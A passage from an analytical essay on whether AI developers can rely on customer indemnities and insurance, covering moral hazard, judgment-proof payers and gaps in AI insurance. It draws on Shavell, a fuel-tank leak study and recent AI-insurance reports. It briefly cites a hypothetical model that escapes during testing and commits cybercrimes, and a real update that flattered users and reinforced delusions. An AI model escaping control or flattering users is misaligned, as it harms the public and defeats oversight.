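| Knowledge of the risk | The parties know more than the authority | The authority knows more than the parties |
| Ability to pay | The parties can pay for all the harm they might do | The harm could exceed their assets |
| Chance of escaping suit | Victims will probably sue | Many victims won't or can't |
| Administrative cost | Accidents are rare and checking everyone is expensive | Checking is cheap, or lawsuits would be constant |

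Shavell concluded that ordinary accidents should be left mainly to liability, but that activities with serious hazards to health or the environment need direct constraints as well. A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984), found that using liability and regulation together is generally better than relying on one. The regulator lacks knowledge, while the parties may lack money or avoid being sued, so each method makes up for some of the other's weaknesses. By analogy, a developer could accept the utility's indemnity and still require the safeguard.

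A developer has to adjust the four grounds somewhat before using them. Unlike most regulators, it may know more about the product than the customer does, so it has to ask whether the payer knows enough and can do anything about the risk. Ability to pay and the chance of escaping suit carry over with little change. Administrative cost is more a reason to prefer a transfer than a condition for one. Reviewing every customer's use in advance is expensive, and most uses never hurt anyone. Lawsuits cost a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim, but they arise only after something has gone wrong. For the valves, a review would cost little compared with an expected loss of $20 million a year.

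For a transfer of liability to be good enough, money must also be able to repair the harm, h. The four grounds omit this requirement because the formula x + p(x)h assumes it.

### Conditions for relying on a transfer

Put together, these arguments suggest that a developer can let a transfer of liability settle the permission decision when:

1. The payer can see how safe the system is, and can influence it.
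2. The payer has enough money or insurance to cover the worst plausible loss.
3. The people harmed will sue successfully, or the payer has promised to compensate them without a lawsuit.
4. Money can repair the harm.

Each condition makes the payer count a part of the victims' loss that it would otherwise leave out of its calculation. The payer would leave out some of the loss if it couldn't see a safety choice, if the loss exceeded its assets, if the harm were spread too thinly for anyone to sue, or if someone died. The real water utility, unlike the hypothetical one with $20 billion to spare, fails the second condition and very likely the fourth.

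The conditions are matters of degree. Shavell points out that if only some injurers have to pay, courts can restore the incentive to take care by raising the damages. If victims collect in half of cases, doubling the award makes the expected payment the same as if they always collected. But this only works when someone can estimate how often victims collect, which would be difficult for AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that AI harms are hard to trace to particular design choices and that responsibility is spread over developers, application builders, deployers and users.

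### A use that passes

Tsoy's example of an ordinary AI deployment is a travel agency's chatbot that answers customers' questions, including questions about canceling a booking, and sometimes gives bad advice about the terms. To see why the developer can safely leave this use to the agency, suppose, with invented numbers, that the chatbot holds 50,000 conversations a year and misstates a refund rule in one of every 1,000, and that each mistake costs a traveler $400. The total loss is $20,000 a year. Regularly testing the chatbot against the agency's refund rules would cost $2,000 and halve the number of mistakes.

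The agency can find the problem because it wrote the refund rules and can test the chatbot on them as often as it wants. It can reduce errors by testing more or by sending every refund question to a member of staff. It can pay $20,000. Travelers know who sold them the ticket and have the booking and probably the conversation in writing, so they can easily make a claim, and a refund would fully make up for their loss.

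The agency will pay for the tests because they save it $10,000. They would still save it $5,000 if only half of the travelers claimed, and it would stop paying for them only if fewer than one in five claimed. The agency also has a reason to care apart from legal liability, since its clients can book elsewhere next time, while a bystander who drinks the utility's water can't respond by switching.

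The developer would learn little by reviewing the agency's plans, and a review might well cost more than the mistakes do. Whether a promise to pay relieves the developer of moral responsibility matters little when $400 refunds are at stake. The developer should still tell the agency about failures it already knows of, such as the model's tendency to invent a policy when it can't find one, because otherwise the agency may not think to test for them.

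## Does indemnity weaken a developer's reasons to make its system safe?

The travel agency can test its chatbot, but the water utility can't test the safeguard, which sits inside the developer's system. The utility may have only the developer's word that the safeguard is running. If the utility has also promised to pay for a disaster, the developer has little financial reason to keep the safeguard running. Economists use the term moral hazard for the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. How much less care the developer takes depends on the terms of the promise.

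### The developer's calculation

A developer that bears the whole loss, L, keeps Shavell's sum of spending on care and expected loss, x + p(x)L, as low as possible. If someone else pays a share s of the loss, the developer instead minimizes

x + (1 − s) · p(x) · L

Another dollar of care is worth spending only while it cuts the developer's own expected loss by more than a dollar. So the developer stops where

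−p′(x) · (1 − s) · L = 1

Here −p′(x) is the fall in the chance of disaster from one more dollar of safety spending. It normally shrinks as x grows, because a sensible developer funds the most cost-effective safety measures first. When s rises, the left side drops below 1 at the old level of spending, so the developer cuts spending, which raises −p′(x), until the left side equals 1 again. When s = 1, the left side is zero at any level of spending, so the developer spends nothing.

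Suppose that the loss is still $20 billion and that every $5 million a year spent on care halves the chance of disaster, which starts at 1 in 1,000.

| Share of the loss someone else pays | Developer's yearly spending on care | Expected yearly loss | Total yearly cost to everyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $7.4 million | $7.2 million | $14.6 million |
| 25% | $5.3 million | $9.6 million | $14.9 million |
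| 50% | $2.4 million | $14.4 million | $16.8 million |
| 64% or more | Nothing | $20 million | $20 million |

Transferring a quarter of the loss does little damage, because the precautions the developer drops were barely worth their cost. Beyond a quarter, the damage grows quickly, and the developer stops spending on precautions altogether when its share of the loss falls to 36%.

Under full indemnity, a developer whose only choice is whether to install the one safeguard saves $5 million a year by leaving it out. The utility would have paid for the safeguard in the earlier bargain, but it has no reason to pay for something it can't check. Even a well-meaning developer with a deadline can put off a safeguard for a few months, and nobody outside will notice.

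Developers do much of their safety work once, for all customers, so what matters is roughly the average share of liability, s, that indemnities cover across those customers. If one customer in ten offers an indemnity, the developer keeps most of its reason to make the model safe, but loses more of its reason to build safeguards that only the indemnifying customers need. And s should count only money the developer will actually receive, so a consumer's promise to cover the developer barely changes it.

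Indemnity also affects how many uses the developer permits. A fully indemnified developer expects to lose nothing by letting its agent run another water network, so it will permit any use that brings in revenue. That leaves only the customers to weigh the risks, which is reasonable only if they know which safeguards the developer has left out.

### What can restore the incentive

People once worried about liability insurance for the same reason. Shavell recounts in *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance* that Europeans in the early nineteenth century thought it immoral and that the Soviet Union banned it completely. In the United States, insurers made about 93% of all payments to people who won injury claims in 1990. If insurance this common removed every reason to take care, the effects should be obvious by now.

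Shavell (1982), in *On Liability and Insurance*, explained why liability insurance need not weaken a person's reasons to take care. In Shavell's later example, a $1,000 safety device cuts the chance of a $100,000 loss from 10% to 7%. If the insurer can see the device, a fully insured person will still buy it, because it lowers the yearly premium from $10,000 to $7,000.

If the insurer can't see whether a policyholder has the device, full cover costs $10,000 with or without it, so nobody buys the device. Shavell's remedy is to leave part of the loss with the policyholder. Someone with only $60,000 of cover bears the other $40,000, so the device saves them an expected $1,200 and is worth buying. The insurer can predict this and charge $4,200 for the policy, which is 7% of $60,000. For many people that is a better deal than full cover.

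A deductible, the part of a loss that the policyholder pays first, works in the same way, but it works badly for rare disasters. To give the policyholder enough reason to take a precaution, the deductible has to exceed the cost of the precaution divided by the reduction in risk. For Shavell's device, that is $1,000 divided by 3%, or about $33,000. The utility's safeguard costs $5 million and lowers the yearly chance of disaster by 1 in 2,000, so the developer would have to keep at least $10 billion of the loss. With a deductible of $100 million, installing the safeguard would save the developer only $50,000 a year in expected losses.

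Policyholders do not always accept a share of the loss. Danzon (1985), in *Liability and Liability Insurance for Medical Malpractice*, noted that American doctors carried virtually complete cover, contrary to what the theory predicts. One reason is that courts make mistakes about negligence, so even careful doctors want protection. Another is that an insurer has less reason to fight a weak claim if the doctor bears part of the loss.

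Conditions on cover can do better than deductibles. Shavell points out that an insurer that can't monitor a policyholder's precautions beforehand may still be able to check them after an accident and refuse to pay if they fell short. OpenAI's copyright indemnity works this way when it excludes customers who switched off its filters. The utility could likewise promise to cover the developer only if the logs show that the safeguard was running. The developer would then face an expected loss of $20 million a year without the safeguard and none with it, so skipping it would no longer make sense, provided the developer could pay.

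This depends on accurate logs and on a contract that defines "running" precisely, since a safeguard can be switched on and still be useless. An audit before anything goes wrong is more expensive but can catch such problems. The utility should be willing to pay a good deal for one, because an audit that got a missing safeguard installed would save it $10 million a year.

Some losses stay with the developer because nobody will cover them. Suppose the disaster would also cost the developer R in lost customers and damaged reputation. Its expected cost becomes x + (1 − s) · p(x) · L + p(x) · R, and the last term remains even when s = 1. R would have to exceed $10 billion to justify the safeguard alone. The largest developers could lose that much, but a startup could not. R also depends on whether the public blames the developer. If newspapers report that the utility flooded a town, the developer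 may lose very little.

Shavell did not conclude that governments should restrict insurance whenever it weakens care. If victims always sue, always collect and receive exactly what they lost, the extra accidents leave them no worse off, and the policyholder and the insurer bear the consequences of their own contract. This is a strong argument for leaving such contracts alone, but it depends on those assumptions, and full compensation is impossible when, for example, a resident drowns because a safeguard was off.

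Shavell's argument also relies on a premium set by an expert, which an ordinary indemnity does not have. In Shavell's account, insurers tend to exclude deliberate carelessness, such as a corporate decision to ignore a safety regulation, because covering it would cost the policyholder more than complying. The utility's lawyers are unlikely to price the risks of the developer's engineering this way, and after the Austro decision, New York courts will enforce an indemnity that covers even gross negligence. A customer eager to use the product may therefore give the developer more protection than a competent insurer would sell it.

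### Leaking fuel tanks

Gasoline stations provide some of the best evidence on whether the terms of cover matter. Their underground steel tanks corrode, and the leaks can reach drinking water. In the late 1980s the US government required station owners to show they could pay to clean up a leak, by buying insurance or joining a state fund. Many states set up funds that charged every owner the same small fee, typically $100 per tank a year, and raised the rest from a fuel tax.

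By the mid-1990s the funds in Michigan and Illinois were insolvent. Illinois raised its tax and kept its fund going. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 its station owners had to buy private insurance. In *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011) compared what happened next in these two states and in Indiana, which had kept its fund.

Private insurers charged more for riskier tanks. One large insurer's yearly price per tank ranged from $185 for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. Double walls added at most $3,000 to the price of a tank and saved the owner more than $5,300 in premiums over 30 years, measured as present value at purchase. A past leak raised the premium by 10% to 20%. One insurer refused to cover a station whose unprotected steel tanks dated from 1975.

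The table gives the share of sites that reported a leak in an average year. It includes sites that had already closed.

| State | 1990–94 | 1996–2003 | Fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Michigan (changed to private insurance) | 6.51% | 2.56% | 3.95 points |
| Illinois (kept its fund) | 5.23% | 2.82% | 2.42 points |
| Indiana (kept its fund) | 3.62% | 1.84% | 1.77 points |

Leak rates fell everywhere because federal rules were forcing owners to replace old tanks. But they fell by 1.53 percentage points more in Michigan than in Illinois, a difference equal to 23% of Michigan's starting rate. Over eight years, that difference amounts to roughly 3,200 leaks and about $400 million in cleanup costs avoided.

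About half of Michigan's extra improvement over Illinois came from stations that stayed open and got rid of more of their old tanks, and the rest came from stations that closed. Stations did not close at a higher rate in Michigan than in Illinois, but the ones that closed in Michigan had been more prone to leaks. The price of insurance seems to have led some of the most dangerous sites to close. This is a bit like a developer refusing its riskiest uses, except that no official had to identify the sites.

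The study is limited because it compares only three states and one policy change. Before the change, Michigan's long-running stations had nearly twice as many tanks over 20 years old as those in Illinois, so they may have had more to gain from the 1998 federal upgrade deadline. Yin and colleagues think it unlikely that privately insured owners simply hid more leaks, because the fine for failing to report one was $11,000 a day and buyers usually test a site before purchase. They also wanted other researchers to repeat the study in the nine states that later closed their funds.

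The experience of the state funds suggests that conditions on cover can be hard to enforce. The funds required owners to meet federal technical standards, but officials often paid for owners who hadn't met them, because refusing would have left the pollution in the ground. An official at the Environmental Protection Agency, the federal regulator, explained that "assured financing for cleanups is a higher goal than bringing non-compliers to justice." After a flood, the utility may well pay for a careless developer too, if refusing would leave the utility's own residents without compensation.

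### Car insurance

Most US states made car insurance compulsory between 1970 and the late 1990s, which let economists study how people drive when someone else will pay for their accidents. *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2003) covers all 50 states and Washington, DC, from 1970 to 1998. Making insurance compulsory cut the share of uninsured drivers by 2.4 percentage points, from about 13%. The paper uses the laws to isolate the effect of people who bought insurance only because they had to, and estimates that each one-percentage-point fall in the share of uninsured drivers raised traffic deaths by about 2%.

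The 2% figure depends heavily on the method Cohen and Dehejia used. When they compared deaths with and without the laws directly, their main estimate showed a small fall and an estimate restricted to the years around each law showed a rise, but neither was statistically significant. They suggest that the laws may also have made the remaining uninsured drivers more careful, since those drivers were now breaking the law, and that this could have hidden part of the effect.

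Cohen and Dehejia also studied no-fault laws, under which drivers' own insurers pay for their injuries and drivers have a limited right to sue each other. These laws resemble a partial liability shield more than an indemnity, because they take away some of the victim's claim. Cohen and Dehejia estimate that the laws raised traffic deaths by about 6%, which would mean 2,400 to 3,200 more deaths a year if applied nationwide.

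Earlier researchers disagreed about whether no-fault laws increase traffic deaths. According to Cohen and Dehejia's review, Landes found in 1982 that they did, and Zador and Lund reran the analysis with more years of data and got the opposite result. Kochanowski and Young in 1985, and later Derrig and colleagues, found no significant effect. Cohen and Dehejia argue that these studies did not separate the effects of no-fault rules from those of the compulsory insurance that usually came with them.

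Later work is also mixed. *On the Road Again* examined US states from 1982 to 2006 and found higher death rates where states had raised the minimum cover drivers must buy. *Drivers Licenses for Unauthorized Immigrants and Auto Insurance* (2020) studied 14 states and Washington, DC, which had begun letting unauthorized immigrants get driver's licenses. Insurance cover rose by about 1%, and so did the number of claims. Collisions also rose in California, but the change had no detectable effect on traffic deaths or on how serious the claims were. The effect of such a small rise in cover on deaths would be hard to detect, and newly insured drivers may simply have reported more of their accidents.

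Car insurance therefore probably has a modest effect on deaths, though the size of that effect is uncertain. Drivers have a reason to be careful that AI developers lack, because a driver who causes a crash is usually in it. Station owners, whose leaks mostly hurt other people, are a closer comparison, so the tank study should count for more here, even though it covers fewer states.

### Insurers as regulators

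Michigan's insurers prompted more care than the state fund had. Some scholars conclude more generally that insurers can do part of a regulator's job. The Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation* argues that government regulators usually have no better information than anyone else and are not paid by results, whereas an insurer that misjudges a risk loses its own money. Baker and Swedloff, in *Regulation by Liability Insurance*, list seven ways in which insurers influence the people they cover, including pricing, deciding whom to insure, managing claims, funding research and dealing with public regulators.

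Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* reports that insurers who couldn't assess the risk of cyberattacks in the 2010s helped make multi-factor authentication standard, so a stolen password is no longer enough to get into an account.

The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz named this idea the "regulation thesis" and are among its main critics. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* summarizes the skeptics' argument that insurers have often failed to control moral hazard, or have set prices too low to win customers, and that some have encouraged box-ticking or helped policyholders avoid liability by hiding information. *The Dark Side of Insurance* adds that insurers can profit from danger. When they pay ransoms to hackers, they fund further attacks, which increases demand for insurance.

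Cristian Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* tries to establish when each side is right. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which helps insurers price AI risk, and so has a commercial interest in the answer, though the company did not fund the research. Trout starts from the point that if a company already had the right incentives, insurance could only add moral hazard. Insurers can therefore reduce harm overall only if something else is already making the company careless and they reduce that carelessness by more than their cover adds to it.

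A company may be careless in this sense because it has too few assets to pay for the harm it could do, expects a government bailout, or has overconfident managers. It may also do too little safety research because competitors can benefit from it for free. Trout finds less scope for insurers when a product injures its own buyers, because buyers can go elsewhere, and the most scope for rare, large accidents that hurt outsiders, such as oil spills. Trout's AI example is a model that escapes during testing and commits major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. This resembles the break-in that led California to sue OpenAI.

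Trout thinks nearly all of these problems affect the leading AI developers. They are racing for market share, and many of their founders are probably too optimistic. They also share a reputation. If one developer caused the AI equivalent of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, the public would distrust all of them, so each would bear only part of the reputational damage from its own accident. This reduces the reputation term in the formula above.

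An insurer that covers several developers could correct some of this. It would pay for an accident at any of them, so it would gain from safety research that no single developer finds worth funding. Car insurers did something similar when they jointly funded a research institute that rates how well vehicles protect people in crashes. The Institute for Law & AI has published a related argument that liability alone can't solve this problem, because safety research is a public good.

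Trout doesn't expect the market to produce such an insurer. Trout proposes a law requiring the major developers to insure against catastrophes, which policies usually exclude, with a single specialized insurer that they would ideally own together. The law would forbid a developer to rely on a "pure captive", an insurer it owns alone, because no outsider would then be checking the developer. Trout argues that a broad requirement to buy a little cover from any willing insurer would work less well.

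Trout's argument that insurance could make AI safer is convincing, but the argument that insurers could achieve this in practice is weaker. Trout relies mostly on theory and doesn't try to estimate the size of the effects. Michigan's insurers could price tank coverage because they had tens of thousands of sites and a record of leaks, and because a tank's age and number of walls are good predictors of the danger. An insurer of AI catastrophes would have a handful of customers and almost no past disasters to learn from. It would also need to judge properties of a model that the developer may not understand. It could still demand audits and set rules, but its premiums would be educated guesses for years.

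Insurers, however, are now pulling back from covering AI damage. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a report that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from business policies, and describes this as "regulating by withdrawal." Exclusions give companies more reason to take care, because they bear more of their own losses. But they also mean that no underwriter is asking about the safeguard, and a customer that has lost its cover may have trouble keeping its promise to indemnify the developer.

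Several startups are offering insurance designed for AI. In a post published by the Institute for Law & AI, an employee of one of them asks whether outside checks of AI systems will turn into box-ticking exercises. *LawAI Research Notes I*, from a personal website, warns that a developer might advertise its insurance policy as proof that its model is safe, and that after an incident the developer might be slower to fix or withdraw the model because the insurer shares the cost of delay. Advertising the policy this way is only a problem if the insurer didn't do its checks properly, but buyers can't easily tell whether it did.

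Insurance also depends on liability. Weil and Arnold (2025) argued this in comments on a draft report for California, which they thought wrongly suggested that insurance alone would make AI companies bear the costs they impose. A company that can't be sued has little reason to buy cover, and an insurer has little risk to price. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, note that California's AI safety law of 2025 limits financial penalties to $1 million. The utility's safeguard costs five times that every year.

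### Which transfers weaken care

The table shows how much the developer would save each year by installing the $5 million safeguard under different arrangements. It assumes that a court would make the developer pay for the disaster no matter how careful it had been, and that everyone could pay what they owed.

| Arrangement | Developer's yearly saving from the safeguard | Installs it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
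| No transfer | $10 million | Yes |
| Utility pays everything | Nothing | No |
| Utility pays everything above $100 million | $50,000 | No |
| Utility pays half | $5 million | Barely worth it |
| Utility pays everything, but only if the safeguard was running | $20 million | Yes |
| Insurer pays everything, same premium for all | Nothing | No |
| Insurer pays everything, premium reflects the safeguard | $10 million | Yes |

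A developer's incentive to be careful depends less on who pays than on whether its own costs change with what it does. Full insurance need not make it less careful, and a large deductible may do little to make it more careful. Contracts that cap what the developer owes its customer also make its costs depend less on its precautions. If the utility could recover at most 12 months' fees for its own damage, which is $2 million in the earlier example, the safeguard would save the developer only $1,000 a year on that part of the loss.

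Liability shields and government backstops can have conditions too, but a legislature has to write them and an agency has to enforce them, and Michigan's fund shows how easily that can go wrong.

An unconditional indemnity does little to weaken a developer's reasons to make its system safe when the customer controls the useful precautions, such as having an engineer approve large valve movements. It is a bigger problem for precautions that only the developer can take and observe, which probably include most of the training and testing of a large AI model. For those, the developer could propose that the indemnity lapse if the safeguard is off, and let the utility's auditor read the logs. A developer that intends to run the safeguard gives up very little by agreeing to this, so the utility should ask why if it refuses.

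## What if the loss is larger than the payer or its insurers can bear?

Suppose the water utility has promised to cover a $20 billion disaster, but everything it owns is worth $2 billion. Once that money is gone, the developer and the residents can't collect any more, whatever a court orders, so the promise covers a tenth of the harm. Lawyers call a party judgment-proof when it has too few assets to pay the damages it could owe. Shavell analyzed the consequences, which go beyond unpaid victims, in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986).

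### A payer with too little to lose

A payer has no financial reason to worry about losses beyond what it owns. With $2 billion at stake and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster each year, the utility's expected loss is $2 million a year. The $5 million safeguard would halve the chance of disaster, saving the utility $1 million a year. So the utility won't ask for the safeguard, even if its engineers could check that it was running and even though it would prevent $10 million a year of expected harm.

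The table repeats the calculation for payers of different sizes, assuming that a court would make them pay however careful everyone had been.

| What the payer owns | Share of the disaster it could pay for | Yearly saving from the safeguard | Worth $5 million? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $100 million | 0.5% | $50,000 | No |
| $2 billion | 10% | $1 million | No |
| $10 billion | 50% | $5 million | Barely |
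| $20 billion | 100% | $10 million | Yes |

A negligence rule works a little better here. If courts held no one liable once the safeguard was running, installing it would remove the whole expected payment instead of half. A payer with $5 billion would then find it worthwhile, but the utility would still save only $2 million.

A payer with few assets is also too willing to go ahead with a risky use. Without the safeguard, the agent causes $20 million a year in expected harm, but the utility expects to pay for only $2 million of it. The utility would therefore use the agent, because doing so saves it $3 million a year.

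The utility probably won't insure itself for the other $18 billion, for reasons Shavell explained. Full cover would cost at least $20 million a year, and $18 million of that would pay for losses that the utility could never have paid itself. The utility would pay the whole premium, while most of the benefit would go to the residents. Fear of bankruptcy might persuade it to pay more than the $2 million it expects to lose, but probably not ten times as much. A company can make the problem worse by putting a risky activity in a subsidiary that owns very little.

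Residents can also sue the utility directly, and whatever it pays them reduces what is left of its $2 billion to reimburse the developer. In a bankruptcy, the developer would normally rank equally with the residents and other unsecured creditors, behind any bank that holds a mortgage on the pipes.

An indemnity that the utility can't fully pay weakens a rich developer's incentives less than one it can. A developer with $30 billion that knows the utility can reimburse only $2 billion of a $20 billion loss still stands to lose $18 billion. A $5 million safeguard saves it $9 million a year, so it installs the safeguard. A startup with $1 billion can't lose more than that, so the safeguard saves it at most $500,000 a year. The startup and the utility together would save only $1.5 million a year, so no indemnity between them gives either one a financial reason to install it.

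### Why shared losses cost so much to insure

An insurer can promise far more than any policyholder owns because few policyholders have accidents in the same year. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms, and each has a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million through a mistake by its own chatbot. The insurer expects 100 claims, or $100 million. If the mistakes are independent, even a year bad enough to happen only once in 200 years brings about 130 claims, so the insurer needs about $30 million on top of what it expects to pay. If investors want 10% a year on that capital, that return adds $300 to each firm's premium, bringing it to $10,300 before the insurer's running costs.

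Now suppose that all 10,000 firms use the same model, and that each year there is a 1% chance of a fault that costs every one of them $1 million. Each firm's risk and the $100 million of expected claims are the same as before. But the insurer now pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other year. It needs $9.9 billion of extra capital, for which investors want $990 million a year. The premium for $1 million of cover rises to $109,000, and most firms would go without.

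Regulators typically require insurers to hold enough capital to survive a once-in-200-years loss (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026, *Underwriting the Agent Economy*). The utility's disaster is a once-in-1,000-years event, so an insurer could meet the standard, cover the utility and still be unable to pay, which would make the insurer judgment-proof too.

Reinsurers, which insure other insurers, reduce the cost by using the same capital to cover many unrelated disasters. Covering the utility alone would tie up $20 billion, at a cost of $2 billion a year, against an expected loss of $20 million a year. If the same $20 billion covered 50 unrelated disasters of this size and rarity, two would strike in the same year only about once in 800 years, and each policyholder would contribute $40 million a year toward the capital. Adding the expected loss brings the utility's premium to roughly $60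 million a year, which is far less than $2 billion but still twice the $30 million that the agent saved in the earlier example.

This works well for a Florida hurricane and a Japanese earthquake, because one doesn't make the other more likely. AI disasters are more likely to happen together. According to Trout and colleagues, three developers supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments. In 2025 OpenAI updated a model to be more agreeable and withdrew the update a week later, after many people found that it flattered users and reinforced their delusions. Nobody lost billions, but a fault in a model that moves money or operates valves could spread in the same way.

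A single appeals ruling that widens liability for AI can also make losses arrive together, because it raises the expected claims against every policyholder at once. Unforeseen changes in legal doctrine helped bring American liability insurance close to collapse in the 1980s.

An AI disaster might also shrink the money meant to pay for it. Trout and colleagues warn that a sudden loss of confidence in AI could cause a market fall, which would hurt even insurers with no AI policies because they hold investments. They add that when one possible loss is much larger than the rest of an insurer's business, selling more policies stops helping, because each one adds exposure faster than it adds premium.

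Some facts suggest that a loss this large is less likely. Developers run several families of models that fail in different ways, and most companies that build on those models keep a backup with a rival developer. The industry also replaces its technology every few months, so weaknesses shared by many AI systems don't stay hidden for decades the way the dangers of asbestos did. None of the shared weaknesses that researchers have found so far has led to a major loss.

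### Berliner's criteria

In 1982 the insurance scholar Baruch Berliner listed eight criteria for whether a risk is insurable, meaning that insurers can estimate it, spread it and price it at a premium buyers will pay. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) condenses them to six and applies them to particular AI failures. The table compares the paper's assessments of an ordinary hallucination and a fault in a widely used model.

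| Criterion | One company's chatbot gives a wrong answer | A model that thousands of companies use develops a fault |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The loss happens by chance | Met | Met, since customers can't choose when it fails |
| Insurers can estimate its probability and size | Met | Partly met, since developers publish accounts of past outages but there are few of them |
| Losses are independent | Met | Not met, since every customer has a claim at once |
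| The largest possible loss has a bound | Met | Not met, since it grows with the number of customers |
| Insurers and buyers can agree on a premium | Met | Not met, since few customers would pay for the capital |
| The policyholder doesn't cause the loss deliberately or through carelessness that the policy encourages | Met | Met, since customers don't control the model |

The lack of an upper bound on losses is a bigger problem for victims than for insurers. An insurer can always limit what a policy covers, which makes the policy sellable but leaves any loss above the limit uninsured.

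The verdict in the last row also depends on the customer being the policyholder. A developer that insured itself against faults in its own model would control the risk that the insurer was covering, so the moral hazard of the hidden safeguard would return. Deliberate attacks fit the criteria even less well, because criminals don't choose their targets at random. Trout and colleagues expect that insurers will always struggle with criminal misuse of AI.

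On these criteria, the valve disaster looks better than a fault in a widely used model, as long as it can happen to only one network. But if the developer permits one utility to use the agent, it will struggle to refuse a hundred others that make the same offer. A flaw in the agent could then flood a hundred towns. Each utility's indemnity might look sound on its own, even though the same few reinsurers backed all of them.

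### What insurers covered and excluded in 2025 and 2026

Insurers took on most of their AI risk by accident. A general liability policy that covers injuries caused by a business may also cover injuries caused by its AI agent, even if the policy never mentions AI. Insurers call this silent coverage. Trout and colleagues report that as of March 2026 it made up more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents, and that nobody had priced it.

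Many insurers are now trying to remove coverage for AI losses. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard forms for American insurers, published exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. Its definition includes any machine-learning system that can create "content or responses", so the exclusions probably apply to agents as well as chatbots. Insurers that use the forms can choose whether to add the exclusions to their general liability policies. W. R. Berkley went further with an "absolute" AI exclusion for several kinds of policy, including those that protect directors and professionals. Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance filed their own exclusions.

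It is hard to say how many policies contain these exclusions. State regulators have approved most of the exclusions insurers have filed, according to Trout and colleagues, but approval only allows an insurer to use the wording. By May 2026, Leung and colleagues had found only press forecasts of exclusions for some of the largest insurers, including Chubb, Zurich and Allianz. Trout and colleagues want regulators to make insurers report how many policies expressly cover AI, which suggests that no good count exists.

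Leung and colleagues tried to map the whole market by comparing 55 kinds of AI failure with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Where an insurer took a position on a failure in its public materials, it claimed to cover the failure in 53% of cases and excluded it in 20%. In the rest, coverage depended on disputable wording. The 53% is an upper bound because it counts advertised coverage, and contracts are often narrower. None of the products covered the combined loss when one model's failure affects many policyholders at once.

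Specialists offer policies written for AI, but with low limits. Armilla, a startup backed by insurers in the Lloyd's of London market, raised its limit to $25 million in January 2026. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, Trout's employer, offers up to $50 million. Trout and colleagues know of no higher limit and think the largest deployments will need ten to a hundred times as much coverage. For the utility, a $50 million policy would cover 0.25% of the disaster's losses.

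A specialist policy may also exclude the failures that matter most to the developer. Insurers exclude large-scale outages at the companies that supply the models, to avoid paying thousands of claims for a single fault, and Trout and colleagues recommend also excluding hallucinations and defects that come from the underlying model. A customer could therefore show the developer a policy that covers the customer's own mistakes but not the developer's. Telling the two apart may take a long investigation, with experts rerunning the same requests on the bare model and checking the customer's data and instructions. If the customer kept no logs, the experts may never find out whose mistake it was.

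An insurer's payout can depend on whether a court counts the damage as one accident or several. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, billions of dollars in insurance payments depended on whether the destruction of the Twin Towers was one event or two. If one bad update made the agent flood three towns, the insurer might well argue that it owed the policy limit only once.

Developers can't buy enough cover either. OpenAI has arranged insurance for emerging AI risks through the broker Aon. Semafor reported that the cover was up to $300 million, a figure that some sources disputed. Even $300 million would cover only 1.5% of the loss from the utility's disaster. Anthropic told investors in a filing that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). EconoTimes reported that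 the filing also warned of industry-wide limits on expertise and capacity.

Companies list everything that could go wrong in this part of a filing, partly to protect themselves if shareholders sue later. The warning is therefore weak evidence about how likely a catastrophe is, but better evidence about what insurance is available, since Anthropic has presumably asked insurers for cover and knows what they offered.

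Trout and colleagues think a large company could buy billions of dollars of AI cover by 2030 if insurers share data on incidents and agree on standards. They expect that a catastrophe costing the low tens of billions would strain private insurers without overwhelming them, and that there would be almost no private cover for losses above $50 billion. On that view, the utility's disaster could eventually become insurable. But many of the contributors work for companies that would sell or arrange the cover, and CSIS estimates that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature.

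### Ways to close the gap

Governments can pay what private parties can't, and have done so in other industries. There are also several ways to make someone bear more of the loss without government payment.

The most direct remedy is to require liability insurance. In 2005, Shavell compared this with a rule that only parties with enough assets may take part in an activity. The asset rule shuts out some poor but careful parties, whom compulsory insurance would let in. Compulsory insurance works well if insurers can see how careful policyholders are, but it can make policyholders less careful if insurers can't.

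A developer can impose either rule by contract without waiting for a legislature. It could permit the valve use only for a utility that has at least $10 billion in assets or insurance, the point in the table at which the safeguard pays for itself. But an insurance requirement that large would currently amount to a ban, because nobody sells such a policy. A developer that thinks the use is too dangerous should probably tell customers, so they don't waste months looking for cover.

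Developers could also insure each other through a mutual, a jointly owned insurer of the kind Trout proposes. Suppose five developers each promise to pay $4 billion whenever one of them causes a $20 billion disaster. No developer would need $20 billion of its own, and each would have a reason to watch the others. But a member would pay only a fifth of the cost of its own disaster, so the safeguard would save that member only $2 million a year, too little for it to install the safeguard. The mutual would have to inspect its members and charge careless ones more, as US nuclear operators do through a mutual that gives discounts for good safety records.

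AI developers are fierce competitors and might not welcome inspectors who answer to their rivals. Members could also keep a promise to pay after a disaster only if they had the money at that time, and a disaster that frightened the public away from AI would cut all five companies' revenue at once. Trout and colleagues mention a related idea with the same weakness, in which the law would make the rest of the industry liable for whatever a bankrupt developer couldn't pay.

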